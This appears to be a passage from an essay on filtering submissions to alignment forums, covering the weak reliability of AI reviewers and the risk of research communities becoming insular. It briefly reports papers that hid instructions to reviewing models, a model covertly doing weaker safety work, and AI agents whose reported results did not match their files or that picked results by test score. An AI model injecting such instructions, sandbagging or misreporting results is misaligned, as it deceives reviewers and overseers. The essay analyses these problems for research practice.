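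Asking a model whether a paper is *good* works much less well. Zhang and colleagues gave their 117 papers to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that reads only the manuscript. It gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, slightly above its estimate of 5.42 for a typical human submission to ICLR. But its scores for human papers that ICLR had accepted were barely higher than for those it had rejected, averaging 5.59 and 5.34, a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a rejected one only about 60% of the time.

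In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the same tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the other AI reviewers were far more critical. Both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An author who shows a moderator a favourable AI review may also have given that review too much weight.

AI reviewers do better when they can see how the authors got their results. When Zhang and colleagues let agents inspect the code and logs as well as the paper, average scores fell by between 0.4 and 0.9 points. In manual checks, the reported results did not match the underlying files in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code.

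In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how well a language model could detect methodological flaws, such as choosing whichever result looked best on the test data, in papers by automated research systems. The model was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, no better than chance, and 74% of the time with logs and code.

A serious flaw can leave no trace in a paper's text. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 sets of five candidate results and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores did best on the test. The system chose that candidate 49% of the time, but it never chose the worst candidate when the scores agreed. A paper that reported only the chosen candidate would have shown no sign of the problem.

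Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code for AI-generated research, and a forum could do the same for experiments. Suppose that 10 of 100 submissions are good, and that a filter classifies 74% of both good and bad ones correctly. Moderators would then have about 31 submissions to read, about 7 of them good, which raises the good share from 10% to 24%. If they never looked at the rest, they would miss about a quarter of the good work. Logs help only if they are genuine, so moderators would occasionally have to rerun an experiment.

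Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding more independent people. If each reviewer's errors have the same variance and any two reviewers' errors have correlation *r*, averaging *n* reviewers leaves a fraction

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

of that variance. With *r* at 0.5, ten models still leave 55% of it, and no number of models can bring it below 50%. Nobody has measured *r* for alignment posts, but it is unlikely to be small, since developers train their models on much of the same text and reward them for similar things. The author's model probably shares these blind spots too. An argument that seemed sound to the model that wrote it will often seem sound to a close relative that checks it, particularly if the mistake is a popular one.

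Models disagree with one another, but their disagreements often reflect differences between the models more than the quality of the paper. At Agents4Science, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3 out of 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.2. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while a human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable experiments. In 2026 Le Guellec and colleagues inserted an error into each of 200 published articles and asked four newer models to review them. One model rejected every article, another mostly recommended minor revisions, and most of the reviews missed the error.

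Authors can also adapt to an AI reviewer. The organisers of Agents4Science found two papers that contained hidden instructions to the reviewing models. Honest authors can cause a subtler problem by revising until the score goes up. *AiraXiv* (2026) describes a publishing platform that handled 114 submissions to a conference on AI scientists, using three AI reviewers and a human expert who made the final decision. The AI scores correlated with the experts' decisions, and papers usually scored higher after resubmission. The papers may have improved, or their authors may have learned what the AI reviewers score highly. Blind grading of both versions by experts could show which happened.

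Alignment researchers have another reason for caution, because OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done weaker work on some safety research. A forum that relied on models to judge such research would need to check that the models were judging it properly.

ICLR's experiment with AI feedback, in which a person kept responsibility for the review, suggests a more modest role for models. A model could run the definite checks on every submission, flag the weakest step it identifies in the argument, and suggest a reading order, while a moderator would decide what to reject. For a conceptual argument, the moderator could also put the model's objection to the author as a question, as Schnell recommends. This exchange would be a small version of Tao's talk, and it works regardless of how the author wrote the post.

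Moderators could also read a random sample from the bottom of the queue. In the example above, the 69 submissions that the filter rejects contain between two and three good ones. A random ten of them would include at least one good submission about a third of the time, so a few months of sampling would give the moderators a fair idea of how many good submissions the filter rejects.

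## When filtering makes a research community insular

Moderators who check a sample of the posts a filter ranked lowest will find only the good posts that they can recognise as good. If moderators, voters and sorting software all undervalue the same kind of work, they won't discover this bias by grading samples themselves. Careful filtering can then make a community insular, meaning that it fails to hear or weigh sound work and criticism from outside.

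### Not hearing outsiders and not trusting them

Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, separates two conditions that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear relevant outside voices, often because nobody thought to include them. In an echo chamber, members distrust outsiders before hearing them and trust one another a great deal. To belong, they have to accept certain core beliefs, some of which justify distrusting outsiders.

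Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Someone in a bubble has no particular reason to dismiss an outsider, so hearing the missing argument can be enough. In an echo chamber, hearing the argument may make matters worse, because members have already learned to distrust people who make it.

Careful people can still form a bubble. Nguyen imagines a person whose friends are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. They keep this person well informed about opera and ballet, but none of them mentions rap or the country's slide into fascism. A forum of careful alignment researchers could have similar gaps.

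Entry rules mainly risk creating a bubble. If LessWrong rejects an economist's first post, or the economist reads the warnings and never submits it, members miss the argument but have no reason to think badly of economists. Giving extra weight to people with status risks creating an echo chamber. Established members' votes count for more on LessWrong, and existing members decide who joins the Alignment Forum. Both arrangements raise insiders' credibility, but Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber also requires distrust of outsiders. That distrust would develop if readers came to treat low karma or a lack of membership as a reason to dismiss an argument.

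LessWrong doesn't meet the full definition, since it does not require agreement and some of its most upvoted posts criticise views that are common there. But Raemon has observed that weak comments gain votes when they agree with the prevailing view. This is a worrying sign because karma then partly rewards agreement, and people who earn it that way get more influence over later votes.

Nguyen also explains why agreement within such a group can be weak evidence. Someone who picks trusted friends because they favour the paleo diet learns nothing from their agreement about it. LessWrong expects newcomers to know the Sequences, so members' agreement on something the Sequences argue for is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Nguyen still gives some weight to scientists who accept climate change on specialists' word, because they have good reasons for trusting those specialists.

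### Longino's four conditions

John Stuart Mill argued that people need open criticism because their judgement is fallible. He thought criticism exposes false beliefs and improves the reasons for true ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002). The philosopher Helen Longino turned this idea into four norms for a scientific community, which Rolin (2021) lists. The last column applies them to the alignment forums.

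| Norm | What it requires | LessWrong and the Alignment Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Public venues | Critics can publish where the community will see it | Good, once moderators have approved the critic |
| Uptake of criticism | The community's beliefs change over time in response, and it does more than tolerate dissent | Nobody seems to have measured this |
| Shared standards | Critics and the people they criticise can appeal to the same public standards | LessWrong publishes its standards, but some are peculiar to the site |
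| Tempered equality of intellectual authority | People may gain weight through knowledge, but not through power or position | Karma gives some people more weight, and reflects both knowledge and popularity |

Uptake, meaning whether criticism changes what a community thinks or does, is the hardest norm to check and probably the most important, since a forum can publish every critic and still carry on as before.

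### A model in which communication does harm

In Zollman's model from *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, exchanging as much as possible can backfire on a community, even though Longino's norms might suggest doing so. A 2010 version of the model works as follows.

1. Scientists choose between two methods whose success rates they don't know. For each method, a scientist's opinion is a beta distribution with parameters α and β, which act like remembered successes and failures. The expected success rate is α/(α + β).
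2. Each scientist uses the method with the higher expected rate a fixed number of times. Nobody tries the other one just to learn about it.
3. Each scientist shares the results with their neighbours in a network. In a ring, everyone has two neighbours, and in a complete network everyone hears from everyone.
4. The scientists update their opinions by Bayes' rule, which here means adding the successes they have seen to α and the failures to β. Then they choose again.

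In Zollman's simulations, groups with more connections between members settled on a method faster, but they less often ended up with everyone using the better method.

A small example shows why. Suppose four doctors have an old treatment that works half the time, and have so much data on it that their estimate no longer moves. A new treatment really works 60% of the time. Each doctor starts with α = 3 and β = 2 for the new treatment, and tries it on 10 patients. A doctor who sees *s* successes among *n* patients gives it up if

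(3 + *s*)/(5 + *n*) < ½.

If all four share their results, each sees the outcomes for 40 patients, and they all give up the new treatment if 19 or fewer are successes. The chance of this is 7.4%. Nobody then uses the treatment, so no new evidence can correct the mistake.

If the doctors see only their own results at first, each has a 16.6% chance of getting four or fewer successes in 10 and giving up on the better treatment. The chance that all four give up is only 0.08%, so in almost every such group somebody continues with the better treatment and can persuade the others to return to it once they share results. Sharing from the start therefore makes each doctor less likely to be wrong after one round, but it also means that if one doctor is wrong, all four are.

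Stubbornness can keep a well-connected group from giving up on a better treatment too soon. If the doctors start with α = 30 and β = 20, they expect the same 60% success rate but hold the opinion more firmly. The chance that they all give up after the first round falls from 7.4% to 0.12%. But doctors this stubborn would also take longer to abandon a new treatment that was worse.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) varies the model's parameters and shows that communication does harm mainly when learning is difficult, because there are few scientists, each round produces little data, or the two methods are nearly equally good. In the example, if each doctor treats 100 patients in the first round instead of 10, the chance that the fully connected group gives up falls below one in 10,000. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that real communities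 would be unwise to communicate less.

Alignment research may be a difficult case, since it has few decisive tests and many of its questions concern systems that don't exist yet. But the model also assumes that scientists run repeated trials and count the successes, which conceptual arguments don't allow, so restricting discussion on a forum because of the model would be a mistake. As in the model, alignment research does seem to benefit when a few people keep working on an approach that most others have dropped. A forum can protect them without limiting communication, for example by checking that its limits on posting don't mostly fall on people who defend unpopular approaches.

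*Testimonial Norms* presents another formal model, in which scientists can misunderstand one another. In this model, communities whose members talk mostly to experts in their own field make discoveries faster, but the results spread less accurately. If that is right, insularity may harm alignment researchers less than it harms legislators and others who have to rely on their findings.

### What studies of the field have found

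Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk have merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their account, recruiting and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company because of what they read on the forums, and spends evenings reading safety papers there.

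Ahmed, interviewed in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), describes the community as tight-knit and well placed to have influence. But outsiders also enter it, sometimes for money. Without looking into the funder's aims, some computer science professors accepted grants that freed them from teaching for a term. Other people told Ahmed that they liked the community but didn't agree with all the ideas, which seems inconsistent with an echo chamber, where members must generally agree to belong.

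The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose contributors reviewed one another's work. Its editors told Hendrix that many of the papers had been hard to publish because earlier reviewers thought them too negative about the field or too quick to generalise. The reviewers may have been protecting the field from criticism, or some of the papers may have had those faults. Having people who share a viewpoint review one another doesn't show which explanation is right, and it can make critics of alignment research insular too.

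A LessWrong user posted the paper's abstract and introduction on the site, and the post drew three comments, none of which discussed the argument. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't work out its main point, the user explained that someone else had written it, and the third comment was about formatting. One neglected post proves little, and the reader's complaint was fair, but Longino's norm of uptake requires more than a place to post.

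#### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked for a divide between safety researchers, who study risks such as deceptive AI systems, and ethics researchers, who study present harms such as discrimination. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 relevant papers by 20,690 authors. They classified a paper as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise.

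Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of links between co-authors stayed within one camp and only 9.5% of papers were mixed. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both lists somewhere in their work, so many people could carry ideas between the camps. An author needed only one paper of each kind to be counted in that 51%.

To see what is peculiar to this divide, they repeated the measurements after shuffling the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors.

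| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest safety–ethics paths that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The last row is better evidence of a divide than the finding Roytburg and Miller emphasise, that contact between the camps depends on a few people. It shows that safety and ethics researchers are about a fifth less likely to be connected within five steps than they would be with random labels. Contact would depend on a few people almost as much with random labels, because a few prolific authors hold most co-authorship networks together.

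Co-authorship also doesn't show whether people read or answer one another. Two researchers can disagree productively for years without writing a paper together. And the study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research appears.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their abstracts. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics and eight papers mentioned race. Eleven percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

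Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. The model had to put each paper in one category, and the definition of ethics covered harms to people and groups, including discrimination, so it would usually have put a paper about racial harm under ethics. In the other study, Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that drawing the line between the fields differently could also change their figures.

A research community is insular when another group has a criticism that applies to its work and doesn't get a hearing. Working on different subjects isn't insular in itself, and a researcher who studies deceptive models doesn't have to study hiring software too. Silva and Oduro's 94% may be a good place to look for such criticism, because ethics researchers have long experience of systems that score well on a benchmark and then harm people in use.

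#### The journalists' case and the field's defence

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives more direct examples. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and so reinvent existing methods. A group of critics compares studies of scheming AI systems with research from 50 years ago on ape language, in which enthusiasts read too much into what they saw. David Krueger, an AI professor, asked alignment researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues. A common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

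These are mostly signs of a bubble, and reading the older papers would fix the first. Established academics seem to distrust the community at least as much as it distrusts them. Krueger has also written that some claims made on LessWrong lead these academics to think its users are confident and ignorant.

Money could make the problem harder to fix. Coefficient Giving, a funder close to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. The article shows that a publication can criticise the field while taking money from its largest backer, but a junior researcher who needs a grant next year may feel less free to do so.

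The field has a reasonable defence, since anyone can read and answer its arguments, and it pays for criticism. In 2022 the effective altruism movement ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of its ideas, and in 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered $225,000 for essays that might change its views on AI. Few academic disciplines do anything similar. Still, the community's own members and funders usually organise these contests and choose the judges. A prize also rewards criticism whether or not anybody acts on it. A year after a contest, organisers could publish a list of what they had changed because of the entries.

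Unknown people do get into the field. Applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Readers replying to the article added that most MATS participants publish at a main conference, that another training organisation advertises on LinkedIn, and that the British government's AI institute offered £15 million in grants to draw in academics. One thought the criticism was a few years out of date. These comments are anonymous and mostly from people who sympathise with the field, but others can check their factual claims.

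Entry is a limited test of openness, however. MATS now admits applicants at a rate nearly as low as Harvard's, so its mentors can easily choose people who already think as they do. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. Most employers would agree, and many sensible decisions like this can make a field insular. A better test would be to follow newcomers who arrive with an unpopular view and see whether established researchers answer them.

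### Outsiders who stay away

Outsiders may hold back from a field even when nobody rejects them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It compares their fields with similar ones whose leading figures had lived. After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with them published more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

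Few of the stars had held posts that let them block papers or grants directly. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, or expected little success while the star's allies were influential. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and biology has laboratories and grant committees that a web forum lacks. Even so, the study gives reason to doubt rejection counts as a measure of openness, since they leave out scientists who never enter a field because of its leading figure.

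### Countermeasures

A forum could estimate how many of its rejected posts were good by having people regrade a random sample of them. LessWrong's public list of rejections makes this easy, but its moderators don't appear to have tried it. The closest precedent is the pair of NeurIPS experiments in which two committees judged the same papers. Even a sample of 200 rejected posts would be informative. If graders found 10 good ones, the true share among all rejected posts would probably be between 2.4% and 9%.

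In an audit of moderation decisions, the choice of graders matters more than the number of posts they grade. Experienced members would catch posts that moderators had misjudged by the site's own standards, but not work that those standards undervalue. If half of the graders came from outside, say from natural language processing for posts about interpretability, the audit would also show where the two groups disagree. Moderators would then know which posts to reread, though the audit wouldn't show which group was right.

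Outside reviewers could also help before editors decide on a submission. Roytburg and Miller recommend mixed review panels and joint conference tracks. They note that even a conference founded to bring safety and ethics together tends to separate the two in its call for papers. An outsider who thinks the whole field is misguided will reject nearly everything, which is no more useful than an insider who accepts nearly everything. Editors need reviewers who doubt the author's answer but think the question is worth asking, and in a small field they may have to pay them.

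Blind judging reduces the influence of an author's status. Major machine-learning conferences already hide authors' names from reviewers, while most forum readers see a name before they vote. LessWrong's moderators admitted that they had been more lenient with established users' machine-written posts, so they could start by hiding names when they discuss doubtful cases. For votes, the site could hide the author and score until a reader has voted. This would suit a proof or an argument better than a report of someone's experience, which readers can't assess without knowing whose it is. Blinding also doesn't hide vocabulary, so a sociologist who writes like a sociologist is still recognisable as an outsider.

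Publishing criteria takes the least effort of these measures, and forums have tried it most. LessWrong lists its reasons for rejection, and arXiv states what an endorser must have published. The Alignment Forum still asks that several members be excited about a person's work, which gives an applicant very little guidance on what to do next. A criterion is useful if someone with no contacts can check it before submitting. Outsiders can also challenge a written criterion more easily than a moderator's unstated impression.
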